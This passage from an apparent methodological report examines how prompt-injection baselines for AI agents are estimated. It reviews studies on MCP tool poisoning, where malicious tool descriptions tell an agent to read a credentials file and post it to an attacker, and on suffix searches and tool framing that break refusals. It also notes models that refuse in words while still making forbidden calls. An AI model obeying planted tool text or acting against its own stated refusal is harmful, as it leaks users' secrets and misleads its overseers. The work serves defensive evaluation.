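
### Figures borrowed from other work

Borrowing a baseline takes almost no work. The developer finds a published attack success rate for an undefended agent and uses it as b, assuming that the model, attacks, surrounding software and scoring are similar enough to give the same result.

Gasmi and colleagues show how much the published figures vary. They compared two ways of connecting models to tools: function calling, in which the application defines the tools in its API requests, and MCP. Simple attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time with function calling and 38.7% with MCP. The paper describes these rates as closely aligned with two earlier benchmarks because they fall between InjecAgent's 24% and Agent Security Bench's 56.44%, but many results would fall within a range that wide.

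The choice of figure greatly affects the filter's gain. The table includes a second figure for Agent Security Bench, 84.30%, which Shahriar and colleagues quote.

| Borrowed baseline | b | Absolute gain (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 24% | 14.0 | 58% |
| Gasmi and colleagues, MCP | 38.7% | 28.7 | 74% |
| Gasmi and colleagues, function calling | 45.3% | 35.3 | 78% |
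| Agent Security Bench, as quoted by Gasmi and colleagues | 56.44% | 46.4 | 82% |
| Agent Security Bench, as quoted by Shahriar and colleagues | 84.30% | 74.3 | 88% |

The absolute gain measured from the last baseline is more than five times the gain measured from the first. A claim of "at least 70%" would hold only if the baseline were at least 33.3%, which is true of every figure except InjecAgent's.

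One benchmark can supply several baselines because its results can be averaged in many ways. Agent Security Bench, for example, covers 13 models, ten injection attacks and an attack on agents' memory. A single paper can also supply several baselines. In another passage, Gasmi and colleagues put the success rate of simple attacks at 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP, which reverses the order of the two designs. Their simple attacks also include denial-of-service attempts to overload a system, which the cloud providers blocked every time. An average that includes those zeros isn't a good baseline for a filter against prompt injection.

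Even a figure for the right model may come from the wrong framework. *AgentCanary* (2026) ran the same tasks with the same judge in three agent frameworks and found a model's security score could differ by up to 15 points between them. No framework was best for every model. One reason was that DeepSeek's model tended to explore by trying tools, and a framework with stricter tool permissions cut these attempts short, leaving more runs incomplete. If a borrowed baseline of 40% could be wrong by 15 points either way, the filter's relative reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 82%.

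A search found no security paper that labels a no-framework baseline "estimated" and documents how it was derived. The closest case is *Kairos* (2026), which presents a system that holds back an agent's actions until a monitor approves them. The paper states clearly which baselines it measured and which it borrowed. On AgentDojo, it measured an attack success rate of 47.0% for the undefended agent, against 2.7% with the system. For two newer benchmarks, AgentDyn and AutoDojo, it took the undefended rates from the benchmarks' own publications and switched to the models used there, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make the comparison fairer.

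| Benchmark | Baseline | Source of baseline | With Kairos | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | Measured | 2.7% | 94% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | Borrowed | 1.7% | 96% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | Borrowed | 8.8% | 83% |

Using the same model removes one important source of error, although the prompts and test software may still differ. On AgentDyn, the claim of "at least 90%" would hold despite a large error, because it needs a baseline of at least 17%, less than half the borrowed figure. On AutoDojo, a smaller error could invalidate the claim of "at least 80%", which needs a baseline of at least 44%, only about eight points below the borrowed one. AutoDojo's attacker also rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, so the defended and undefended agents didn't face identical attacks.

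### Correcting a proxy with a small sample

If the developer can run the minimal loop on some of the attacks, a statistical method called prediction-powered inference can use those runs to correct the proxy. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. In AI evaluation, researchers mostly use it to correct a model judge's ratings with a small number of human ratings. The same mathematics works if the proxy is a direct test of the model and the true result comes from the loop.

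The developer runs the direct test on a large set of attacks, and runs both the direct test and the loop on a separate, smaller set. The estimate is

b = (average direct result on the large set) + (average of loop result minus direct result on the paired set)

Suppose 30% of 1,000 attacks succeed in the direct test. Among 100 attacks run in both the direct test and the loop, 16 succeed only in the loop and 4 succeed only in the direct test, so the average correction is +12 percentage points. Adding this to 30% gives an estimated baseline of 42%.

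For results of this kind, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance that can be written as

variance of b = p(1 − p)/n + (d − c²)/m

Here p is the average direct result on the n attacks in the large set, c is the average correction on the m paired attacks, and d is the share of paired attacks on which the two tests disagree. In the example, d is 0.20 and the variance is 0.0021, so the 95% interval for b runs from 33% to 51%. The filter's relative reduction is 76%, with a range of 70% to 80% if f is fixed at 10%. The uncorrected proxy would have given a reduction of 67%, which is outside that range.

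About 90% of the variance comes from the 100 paired attacks, so adding thousands of direct tests would hardly narrow the interval. The developer could even use the loop results alone. If 42 of the 100 paired attacks succeeded in the loop, the interval would be 32% to 52%, only slightly wider than with the direct tests included. The 1,000 direct tests add about as much precision as 18 more runs of the loop.

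A tuning weight, λ, makes better use of them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form:

b = λ × (average direct result on the large set) + (average of loop result minus λ × direct result on the paired set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the direct tests. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the direct test is badly biased. In the example, the best value is about 0.58, which narrows the interval to between 34% and 50% and makes the direct tests as informative as about 47 extra runs of the loop. Tuning is most useful when the direct test is a poor proxy for the loop. If the two tests disagreed on 40 of the 100 paired attacks with the same average correction, the untuned interval would be 30% to 54%, wider than the interval from the loop results alone. The best λ would be 0.15, and the direct tests would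 add almost no precision.

The method requires the paired attacks to be a random sample of the same kind of attacks as the large set. If a developer ran the loop only on attacks that had already succeeded in the direct test, the correction could never be positive. In the example, 26 of the 30 paired attacks that succeeded directly also succeeded in the loop, so using only those 30 would give a correction of −0.13 and a baseline of 17% instead of 42%.

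The usual formula for the interval becomes unreliable with very small samples. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for the method, suggests intervals based on resampling instead. A developer with many models and only a few loop runs for each may also want to share information between models. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) gives a method for this, but proves that it improves on a tuned estimate only if the relationship between proxy and truth is nonlinear. Any rescaling of a yes-or-no result is linear, so the proxy would need to be a graded score, such as a rating from 0 to 100.

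Ghosh and colleagues collected the kind of paired data the method needs, though they used it to check a model judge. People and the judge rated the same 99 reports as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average human rating was 0.30 and the average judge rating was 0.27, so the correction is +0.03. Its 95% interval, calculated from the reported rates of disagreement, is about −0.02 to +0.08. A developer could add this correction to the judge's scores for the research assistant, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in a different loop.

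### Bounds without paired data

A developer who can't run the loop may still be able to work out the highest and lowest values b could take. They can then use that range instead of making an assumption about the missing data.

Trials in which the agent never saw the attack are a simple case. *From Monoliths to Swarms* classifies a trial as inconclusive if the agent never reached the attack and gave no warning about it. Suppose an undefended agent saw the attack in 60 of 100 trials and the attack succeeded in 18 of those 60. If the agent had seen the attack in all 100 trials, the success rate would have been between 18% (if the other 40 attacks had all failed) and 58% (if they had all succeeded). If we assume the other 40 would have succeeded at the same rate as the 60, the estimate is 30%. If the 10% attack success rate with the filter comes from tests in which the model always saw the attack,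 the filter reduces attack success by between 44% and 83% in relative terms.

Bounds also help with composition when the developer has a rate for each step but doesn't know how the steps overlap. An attack that must pass every step can't succeed more often than it passes the hardest one, so with rates of 0.95, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, b is at most 30%. The lower bound is the sum of the rates minus one less than the number of steps, or zero if the result is negative. Here 2.95 minus 3 is negative, so the lower bound is zero, and the rates alone can't rule out a baseline at which the filter has no benefit. For the ten poisoned documents with a 5% chance each, the probability of at least one success is between 5% and 50%. It reaches 50% only if no two documents succeed in the same run.

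Bazinska and colleagues suggest using the lowest score in a chain of snapshots as a lower bound on the risk of the whole attack, because an attacker could also succeed by other routes. But for any single route, the lowest score is an upper bound. If an attack has three steps and each succeeds half the time once the previous one has succeeded, the route works 12.5% of the time, while the lowest score is 50%. Other routes might raise the overall success rate to at least 50%, but the snapshots don't show that they do.

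A developer can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions. For example, if a loop only makes an attack harder, the single-state score is an upper bound on b. This assumption needs evidence from similar agents, because a loop also gives the model later chances to act on the planted text. Without that evidence, the developer should report the wider range.

The table compares the six methods. Costs are relative to running the minimal loop on every attack.

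| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Likely direction of error in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | Very low: one prompt per attack | The model acts in a loop as often as it complies in a direct prompt | Either: too low if it refuses in chat but acts with tools, too high if it would often miss the attack in a loop |
| Single-state test | Low: one call per attack, plus the work of building each snapshot | The next output decides the result of the run | Too high if the agent rarely reaches the attack or later steps remove it, too low if the harm comes later |
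| Composition | Moderate: a separate test for each step | Attacks that pass one step are typical of all attacks at the next | Too low if the same attacks do well at every step or have several chances, too high if different attacks do well at different steps |
| Borrowed figure | Almost none | Model, attacks, framework and scoring match the original study | Unknown; too high if the source reports its most successful attacks |
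| Calibrated proxy | Higher: the loop must run on a sample | The paired attacks are a random sample of the whole set | None on average, but the interval is wide if the sample is small |
| Bounds | Very low once some data exist | The stated limits are correct | None if the limits hold, but the range may be too wide to support a claim |

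## Why refusals in chat do not predict actions with tools

Several research teams have tested the same models on matched requests with and without tools. Their data show how inaccurate a chat-based baseline would have been. This baseline is the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse in conversation.

Most of these tests use harmful requests from the user, such as an instruction to open a patient's record without authorisation. A prompt injection arrives in a document or web page instead, and a model may respond to it differently. The results therefore apply more directly to claims that a framework prevents misuse than to claims that a filter blocks injected instructions.

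### Matched requests in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. The prompts form matched triplets, with one version in plain chat, one that offers the model tools, and one that offers the same tools but adds pressure or jailbreak-style wording. The researchers ran the 384 harmful triplets on five open models.

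Each of the four fields has five tools, such as one that places trades and one that changes grades. Each of the twenty tools has a forbidden-action rule that checks the arguments of every call to it. One rule, for example, fires if the call leaves out a required approval ticket. The rules raised false alarms on only 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the model had refused in the chat replies, and a second Claude model agreed with it on 97.4% of a sample of 538.

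The study's main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made unsafe calls on 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%. Command-R-7B had the lowest conditioned divergence, at 10% (25 of 256). These counts are calculated from the published rates. With the added pressure, conditioned divergence ranged from 10% to 66%.

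A model can't change this score simply by refusing more or fewer requests in chat, because the measure ignores the requests it didn't refuse. For the same reason, conditioned divergence can't supply a baseline by itself. If r is the refusal rate in chat, Δ is the conditioned divergence and u is the share of unrefused requests that led to an unsafe call with tools, then

b = rΔ + (1 − r)u

A chat-based estimate replaces all of this with 1 − r. That would be exact if no refused request led to an unsafe call and every unrefused one did. The value of u was 62% for Qwen but only 14% for Command-R, so most of the requests that Command-R did not refuse in chat led to no unsafe call when it had tools.

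### The error in a chat-based baseline

The table compares the two rates for each model under ordinary tool prompting. The last two columns show the relative reduction a developer would calculate for a framework with an attack success rate of 10%.

| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe calls with tools | Error in chat-based b (points) | Reduction, chat-based b | Reduction, measured b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
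| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | −29.7 | 60% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | −4.9 | 58% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | +19.5 | 73% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | +21.1 | 82% | 72% |
| Command-R-7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | +22.1 | 70% | 11% |

With Command-R, the developer would claim a 70% reduction in unsafe calls when the framework had removed about a tenth of them. With Qwen, the same method would understate the framework's effect by 22 points. The method also ranks the models incorrectly. Llama and Qwen look safest in chat, but Command-R and Gemma made the fewest unsafe calls.

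No single correction fixes these estimates. They are 5.6 points too high on average, but subtracting 5.6 from each would increase Qwen's error to 35 points and still leave Command-R's estimated baseline at more than twice its measured value. A single multiplier would not work either, because Qwen's estimate would have to be multiplied by 2.2 and Command-R's by 0.34.

Llama's estimate is close only because two kinds of error nearly cancel. Llama made unsafe calls on 67 requests that it had refused in chat, and made none on 48 that it had not refused. The proxy was therefore wrong about 115 of 384 requests, or 30%. Even the small net error is doubtful, because Llama's unsafe rate is 28.9% in the main comparison but between 45% and 61% in the paper's later experiments. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large, so the chat-based estimate may be far too low.

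A model's refusal of a request in chat weakly predicts whether the same request will lead to an unsafe tool call. In all five models, requests that the model hadn't refused in chat were more likely to lead to an unsafe call, but only by 4 to 25 percentage points. Chat results would therefore add little precision, even to an estimate calibrated on a sample of tool runs.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that text-only evaluations overestimate the safety of agents with tools. This is a fair description of the requests the models refused in chat. Their figures support the same claim about overall rates for Qwen and perhaps Llama, but suggest the opposite for the other three models.

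Some of the error arises because refusals and unsafe calls measure different things. A model that doesn't refuse may still write something vague or harmless, whereas a call counts as unsafe only if it breaks a specific rule. The tool prompts also name specific tools, unlike the chat prompts. The harness never ran the calls, so an unsafe call isn't necessarily a completed attack. The five models are small or fairly old, so current frontier models may not show the same pattern.

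### The same request with tools added step by step

Rodríguez and colleagues removed most of the difference in wording by keeping the text of each request the same in every setup. They took the requests from AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful agent tasks.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in plain chat and 96.3% with an agent-style system prompt but no tools. Its refusal rate fell to 39.5% when the tools were visible but it was still instructed to answer in prose, and to 9.6% when it was instructed to act. The other seven models also refused less often when instructed to act, by 15.5 to 67.3 percentage points. Without tools, the agent-style system prompt had little consistent effect. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop, depending on the model.

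Here every chat-based baseline would have been too low, whereas three of Gupta and colleagues' five were too high. This is partly because seven of these eight models refused at least 89% of the requests in chat, so their 1 − r is close to zero and the true rate could hardly be lower. The explicit instruction to call a tool also raises the true rate by increasing the number of calls.

A baseline that is too low can make a security gain look like a loss. Qwen3-32B failed to refuse 3.2% of requests in chat but made the harmful tool call on 70.5% when told to act. A framework with a 10% attack success rate would seem to have tripled successful attacks if compared with the chat rate, though it would have cut them by 86% from the rate measured with tools.

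The size of the correction also varies between studies of the same model. Rodríguez and colleagues found that refusals by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, fell 20 points, from 99.8% to 79.4%. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, which compares 1,040 matched pairs of prompts, reports that they fell 40 points, from 85.2% to 45.0%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the chat-based baseline was about 5 points too low on Gupta and colleagues' prompts and 28 points too low on the AgentHarm requests.

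Rodríguez and colleagues scored a single exchange, so they also checked their results against full runs of several turns. Refusal rates in the two settings differed by 6 points on average, in no consistent direction. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, refusing 7.5% of requests in a single exchange and 31.6% in full runs. These rates cover a larger set of requests, including some that hint at which tool to use. Models that called the harmful tool also didn't always complete the task. Among full runs with such a call, the share that met every criterion for completion ranged from 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B to 59.4% for Gemma-4-31B. A rate of harmful calls can therefore be well above an attack success rate that counts only runs that achieve the attacker's goal.

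The gap between chat and tools grew when the researchers attacked the refusals. For each model, they chose 8 to 12 requests that it refused in both settings, then used an automated search to alter a short suffix for up to 40 steps. For Llama-3.1-70B, the search broke every refusal with tools and none in chat. For Gemma-4-12B, it broke 20% with tools and none in chat. The samples are tiny, but the direction was the same in all seven models. A chat-based baseline measured under this kind of attack would have been too low for most of them, even on requests where the ordinary test showed no gap.

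### Refusing in words while making the call

Larger commercial models show a related mismatch. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models had tools in every run, and they compared each run's final text with its tool calls. Gupta and colleagues incorrectly describe the study as posing each request once in chat and once with tools.

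The study varied the system prompt in three ways. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text in 266 runs but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The lowest share of refusing runs with a forbidden call was 1.0%, for Claude with a prompt that stressed safety.

These figures also allow a version of the chat calculation for newer models. Suppose a developer read only the final text and counted every run without a clean refusal as unsafe. For GPT-5.2 with the tool-encouraging prompt, the estimated unsafe rate would be about 65%, while the true rate is 84%. For Claude with the same prompt, the estimate would be roughly 45% (the published figures are too rounded to give an exact rate), while the true rate is 26%. Again, the estimate is too low for one model and too high for the other, even though the text and the tool calls come from the same runs.

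A refusal alongside a forbidden call doesn't always mean that the model said one thing and did another. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text after all the calls had finished, so a run counts as a mismatch if the model opened a protected record and then declined to reveal its contents. They argue that the call is already a violation, which is reasonable for a breach of access rules. But if the attacker's goal is to obtain the data, the attack failed.

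Their results also bear on the objection that Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts name specific tools. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote each request in two forms, one naming the tool and one describing only the goal. Five of the six models showed no significant difference between the two forms. GPT-5.2 behaved safely 10 percentage points less often when the prompt named the tool. Naming tools probably explains some of the gap for some models, but it's unlikely to explain most of it.

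The system prompt mattered far more. GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls in 27% of runs with the safety prompt, 69% with the neutral one and 84% with the one encouraging tool use. Against a framework rate of 10%, those baselines give reductions of 63%, 86% and 88%, so a developer who measures a baseline with tools must still choose the prompt carefully.

### How readily a model uses tools

The simplest explanation for a low unsafe rate is that the model rarely calls tools. Command-R called one on only 11% of Gupta and colleagues' harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low baseline therefore reflects inactivity more than caution. A framework that prompted it to use tools more often could raise its attack success rate without weakening any safeguard. When the system prompt encouraged tool use,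 Command-R's conditioned divergence rose from 8% to 18%.

Cartagena and Teixeira found the same effect in larger models. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool call at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models' safe rates were much closer, at 11% to 24%. Encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools raised its safe rate from 21% to 50%, mainly because it made no calls in 35% of runs instead of 7%. The researchers couldn't explain why.

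A model that refuses a harmful request usually makes no tool call, so looking only at runs with a call discards most of the successful refusals. The narrower range in those runs therefore doesn't prove that the models are equally safe. Benign requests are a better check. If a model uses tools freely on harmless tasks but not on harmful ones, the difference probably comes from a deliberate policy learned in training rather than a general reluctance to act.

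### Inability to act

A model without tools may decline a request because it can't carry it out. If a judge counts "I don't have access to that system" as a refusal, the chat-based baseline comes out too low.

Rodríguez and colleagues didn't count these replies as safety refusals, so inability can't explain most of the drops they report. In plain chat, replies that cited only a lack of access made up 0.2% to 5.2% of responses to harmful requests. They were much more common for benign requests, reaching 44.5% for Gemma-4-12B. Inability may explain more of the drop for the two Llama models, which refused 65% and 71% of harmful requests in chat without giving a reason.

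### A weaker internal refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They recorded each model's activations just before it produced its first word, then subtracted the average for benign chat prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". A prompt's refusal signal is how far its activations lie along this direction.

The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and didn't change significantly in Llama. A weak signal also predicted unsafe calls. When an unsafe run and a safe run were paired at random, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

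The researchers then restored the signal in tool runs to its value in the matching chat run. If the weak signal had caused the unsafe calls, most of them should have disappeared. Only 13% to 34% did in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Command-R. In Gemma, 90% disappeared, but Gemma had made unsafe calls on only 13% of the 300 prompts. In all five models, the calls that disappeared did so mostly because the model stopped calling tools, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were still unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than which action it takes.

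Strengthening the signal further had a similar drawback. In Mistral and Llama, the setting that eliminated nearly all unsafe calls also eliminated 87% to 90% of calls on benign requests. What the direction represents is also in doubt. Removing it should reduce refusals in chat, and it did in Command-R, Mistral and (slightly) Llama, but Qwen and Gemma refused more.

Rodríguez and colleagues' experiments suggest a different account. The team also contrasted harmful with benign prompts, but calls the result a harm direction. A direction computed from chat prompts alone still distinguished harmful from benign requests in tool prompts, scoring 0.76 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. At the same reading along this direction, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. On this account, a model represents the harm in both settings but needs a stronger reading before it refuses to make a tool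 call.

They also found that tools shift a model's activations in many directions at once, and that the shift along the harm direction was no larger than the shift along a typical random direction. The fall that Gupta and colleagues measured could therefore be a side effect of this general shift, which weakens the case for a specific loss of the refusal signal. The two teams mostly tested different models, so the question is still open.

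Neither account explains the difference. Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that developers train refusals mainly on text and that this training therefore carries over only partly to tool calls, but their data can't test this. If they're right, the gap will depend on how each developer trains each model, and a correction estimated on one generation of models may not work for the next.

### Retesting attacks that had already failed

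*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that some attacks work only inside an agent. The study attacked gpt-oss-20b both directly and inside a sales assistant made up of six cooperating agents. It scored the text of the model's replies in both settings, which avoids the mismatch between chat refusals and tool calls, but its method of choosing attacks is flawed.

The study began with 50 harmful objectives and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked plainly. A second model then rewrote each request for up to four rounds to try to get past the refusal. This succeeded for 15 of the 38 objectives, or 39.5%.

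To test the agent, the researchers recorded 29 points at which the sales assistant called the model during a run, along with the full context of each call. They retried 15 of the 23 failed objectives at these points, this time for up to five rounds. The average success rate was 46% at points involving a tool call and 37% elsewhere. They call the successes "agentic-only" vulnerabilities because the same objectives had failed against the model alone.

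The baseline is zero because the study chose objectives that had failed under direct attack. Some would probably have succeeded on a second direct attempt, since both the model and the attacker vary from run to run. The number depends on how much the objectives differ in difficulty. If all 38 were equally hard, another round of direct attacks on the failures would succeed about 39.5% of the time, which falls between the two rates inside the agent. If each objective always succeeded or always failed, the repeat would give 0%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, but the study did not repeat the direct attacks, so it is unknown.

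Each objective also had many more chances inside the agent. With 29 independent attempts, an attack that works 10% of the time would succeed at least once in 95% of cases. If an attack fails in one direct attempt and then succeeds in one of many attempts inside the agent, that is therefore weak evidence that it needs the agent.

The same study also selected prompts in the opposite way. The researchers took the 15 prompts that had succeeded against the model alone and inserted them at the 29 points in the agent's run. The baseline is 100% by construction, because every prompt had already worked once. As user messages, the prompts succeeded 57% of the time on average. This 43% drop could come entirely from repetition rather than from the agent, because prompts chosen for one success often fail when repeated. When Wicaksono and colleagues replayed successful prompts from their attacks on the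 agent in exactly the same context, the success rate fell by 50% to 80%.

Because of the same effect, a developer who tests a filter only on attacks that beat the bare model could report a substantial gain even if the filter does nothing. Rerunning every selected attack without the framework, with the same number of attempts, would replace the artificial 0% or 100% with a measured baseline.

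## Measuring the same model with and without a framework

Researchers can measure a baseline instead of estimating it by running the model in a bare tool loop on the same attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli did this alongside their tests of eleven frameworks. Their raw API result is a baseline for all eleven, and the full set of results shows how much a claimed gain depends on the comparison a developer chooses.

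### Tool poisoning in twelve set-ups

The attacks in the study arrive through MCP. An agent's MCP client requests a list of tools from each connected server. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs, and the framework copies this text into the model's input. Anyone who controls a server can therefore plant instructions in a tool's description, schema or response. The protocol doesn't limit the content or length of a description.

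In each trial, the agent had access to a legitimate server and a malicious one. The legitimate server offered five tools for handling files and sending web requests. The malicious server offered tools with poisoned text, such as an instruction to read a credentials file and post its contents to an outside address. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's workspace and gave the agent a harmless request.

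The 45 scenarios, 18 models and 12 set-ups make 9,720 trials. An attack counted as successful if either of two independent checks found evidence of it. One check looked for the attacker's address or the secret in the tool calls that the agent sent, and ignored any call that the model wrote but the framework never sent. The other searched the log of a server that stood in for the attacker's.

Of the 2,113 successes, 255 delivered the secret to the attacker's server and 487 contacted that server without delivering it. The remaining 1,371 were counted as successes because of a tool call alone. Most of these could not have produced a web request, because 1,067 were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and returned a dummy reply, and 290 only read a planted file.

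The raw API row still measures the models in a small tool loop. Requests in every set-up also went through a proxy to Amazon's Bedrock service, and in seven of the set-ups, Bedrock itself rejected one scenario because the tool's name contained a line break. The row may also be mislabelled, because the tables list the raw API but one passage of the paper includes the OpenAI Agents SDK, which is a framework, among the twelve. The released code is worth checking before using this row as a no-framework baseline.

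### LangChain's gain against different reference rows

With LangChain, the most downloaded of the eleven frameworks, 192 of 792 attacks succeeded (24.2%), compared with 200 of 792 (25.3%) with the raw API. The table shows LangChain's gain against this baseline and other rows a developer might choose.

| Reference | Attack success rate | LangChain's absolute gain (points) | LangChain's relative reduction |
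|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 34.4% | 10.1 | 29% |
| CrewAI | 26.1% | 1.9 | 7% |
| Raw API | 25.3% | 1.0 | 4% |
| All 12 set-ups together | 22.9% | −1.3 | −6% |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | −7.7 | −46% |
| AG2 | 4.6% | −19.7 | −431% |

Only the comparison with the raw API tests whether LangChain makes a bare model safer. The 29% reduction is useful to a team considering a switch from smolagents, but it isn't evidence that LangChain adds any protection. LangChain has no check for poisoned descriptions, and its maintainers told the researchers that the library was the wrong place for one.

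The average of all 12 set-ups is a poor reference because it includes LangChain itself and the unusually low rates of AG2 and Pydantic AI. Leaving out those two raises the average to 25.5% and changes LangChain's result from a 6% increase to a 5% reduction.

A developer who sees all the rates before choosing a reference can almost always find a gain. Compared with smolagents, even the raw API shows a reduction of more than a quarter, although it has no framework that could have produced it. Developers should choose the reference row before running the tests, based on the claim they want to make.

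The 4% reduction against the raw API is also too small to distinguish from chance. If the trials were independent, its 95% interval would run from a 19% reduction to a 14% increase. A paired test could be more precise, but the published tables give only totals.

### Low rates without a deliberate defence

AG2's attack success rate is 82% lower than the raw API's. Of the 37 attacks that succeeded against AG2, 24 only got the agent to read a planted file, and 13 got it to put the attacker's address in a call that never led to a web request. If success required contact with the attacker's server, AG2's rate would be zero and the reduction would be 100%.

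AG2's executor, which rarely completed the malicious calls, may fail to complete legitimate requests too. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often agents finished the user's task when there was no attack, so their results can't show whether AG2 is safer or just less capable.

Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names, which affected the 14 scenarios that reuse a legitimate tool's name. The rejection blocks the attack but also the user's task, and an attacker could probably avoid it by choosing a new name.

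The researchers' code also affected this comparison. In five set-ups, including LangChain and smolagents, the framework's adapter would have failed or dropped one of two tools with the same name, so the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version. If LangChain's adapter had been left to fail in all 14 affected scenarios, its attack success rate would have been about 16.7%, almost the same as Pydantic AI's 16.6%. This estimate assumes that attacks in those scenarios succeeded about as often as the rest. Much of the apparent difference between the two frameworks could therefore come from how the researchers connected the tools.

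Merging the lists doesn't explain the high rate for smolagents, because the other four set-ups with merged lists had rates between 23.4% and 25.2%. The researchers suggest that smolagents' Python format for tools bypasses safety training based on structured tool definitions, but they didn't test this by changing the format alone.

The paper's one deliberate defence is a scanner that checks tool descriptions for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The scanner was tested only on the descriptions, not in agent runs, so its effect on the attack success rate is an estimate.

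If the 20 rejected scenarios succeeded as often as the others, the scanner would lower the raw API's rate from 25.3% to about 14%, a reduction of 44%. The true reduction is probably smaller, possibly much smaller, because the scanner missed payloads written in other languages, which succeeded 66% of the time according to the paper, and attacks on tool parameters, which succeeded 52%.

### Skipped trials, errors and repeat runs

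The comparison isn't perfectly matched because some trials are missing. The numbers of skipped trials suggest that DSPy, Agno, CrewAI and smolagents were the four set-ups that could not run GPT-5.5. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded only 12.4% of the time elsewhere, so leaving it out makes these frameworks look more vulnerable. If attacks on GPT-5.5 had succeeded as often in Agno as elsewhere, Agno's overall rate would be 24.9% instead of 25.6%, which is slightly below the raw API's rate rather than slightly above it.

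The published rates exclude 237 trials that ended in errors. Including them would hardly change the overall rate, which would be 22.4% if every error counted as a failed attack and 24.9% if every error counted as a success. But the raw API and LangChain had no errors, while CrewAI had 80 and Semantic Kernel had 84. Depending on how the errors are counted, CrewAI's rate is between 23.4% and 33.9%, so its effect relative to the raw API could range from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase.

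These extremes are unlikely, and the causes of the errors help narrow the range. Service failures caused 42 of Semantic Kernel's errors, all with Amazon Nova Pro, the most vulnerable of the 18 models, so Semantic Kernel's average leaves out nearly all its trials with that model. If attacks had succeeded in those 42 trials at Nova Pro's usual rate of 49.7%, Semantic Kernel's rate would rise from 23.7% to 25.1%, almost exactly the raw API's rate.

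CrewAI has the opposite problem. It lost 43 of its 45 trials with Claude Fable 5, the most resistant model, because the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model answered. Counting these as failed attacks lowers CrewAI's rate from 26.1% to 24.6%. The raw API had no errors with Claude Fable 5, so the raw API's harness may have recorded the same kind of block as a failed attack. If so, part of the difference between the two rows comes from how the harnesses handled empty replies.

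The researchers also ran the whole set of trials twice with the same code and model versions. The overall attack success rate changed by 0.1 points, and no framework's rate changed by more than 1.6 points. LangChain's one-point advantage over the raw API is within this range. Of the 9,720 individual trials, 635 (6.5%) had a different verdict the second time, but these changes largely cancelled out in the averages.

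Repeat runs can't reveal errors that affect both runs equally, such as those from a harness that always keeps the malicious version of a tool.

### Large effects on individual models

A chi-squared test found no significant difference between the raw API and the eight frameworks with similar rates (p = 0.91). The researchers treat this test as descriptive because all set-ups share the same models and scenarios. The test also does not account for the pairing between trials, so it could miss small but real differences.

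For some individual models, the differences between frameworks are larger than these averages show. For each model, Shaikh and Montaruli calculated the gap between its highest and lowest rates across the nine set-ups. The median gap was 10.2 points. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 had no gap, while Llama 4 Maverick had a gap of 36.5 points.

Some of this is chance, because each model had only 45 trials in each set-up. The repeat runs give a rough idea of how much. If an attack succeeds with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Setting the average disagreement to 0.065 gives each rate a standard deviation of

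√(0.0325/45) = 0.027, or 2.7 points

If all nine frameworks were identical, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would then average about 8 points. The median gap of 10.2 points is only slightly larger, so for a typical model the choice between these set-ups may matter little. But the measured gap for Llama 4 Maverick was 36.5 points, well above the average of about 22 that chance would produce even if every one of its trials were a coin toss.

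A developer who uses Maverick therefore can't rely on the pooled 25.3% as a baseline or on the finding that most frameworks make no difference. They need to run Maverick both in a bare loop and in the framework they plan to use.

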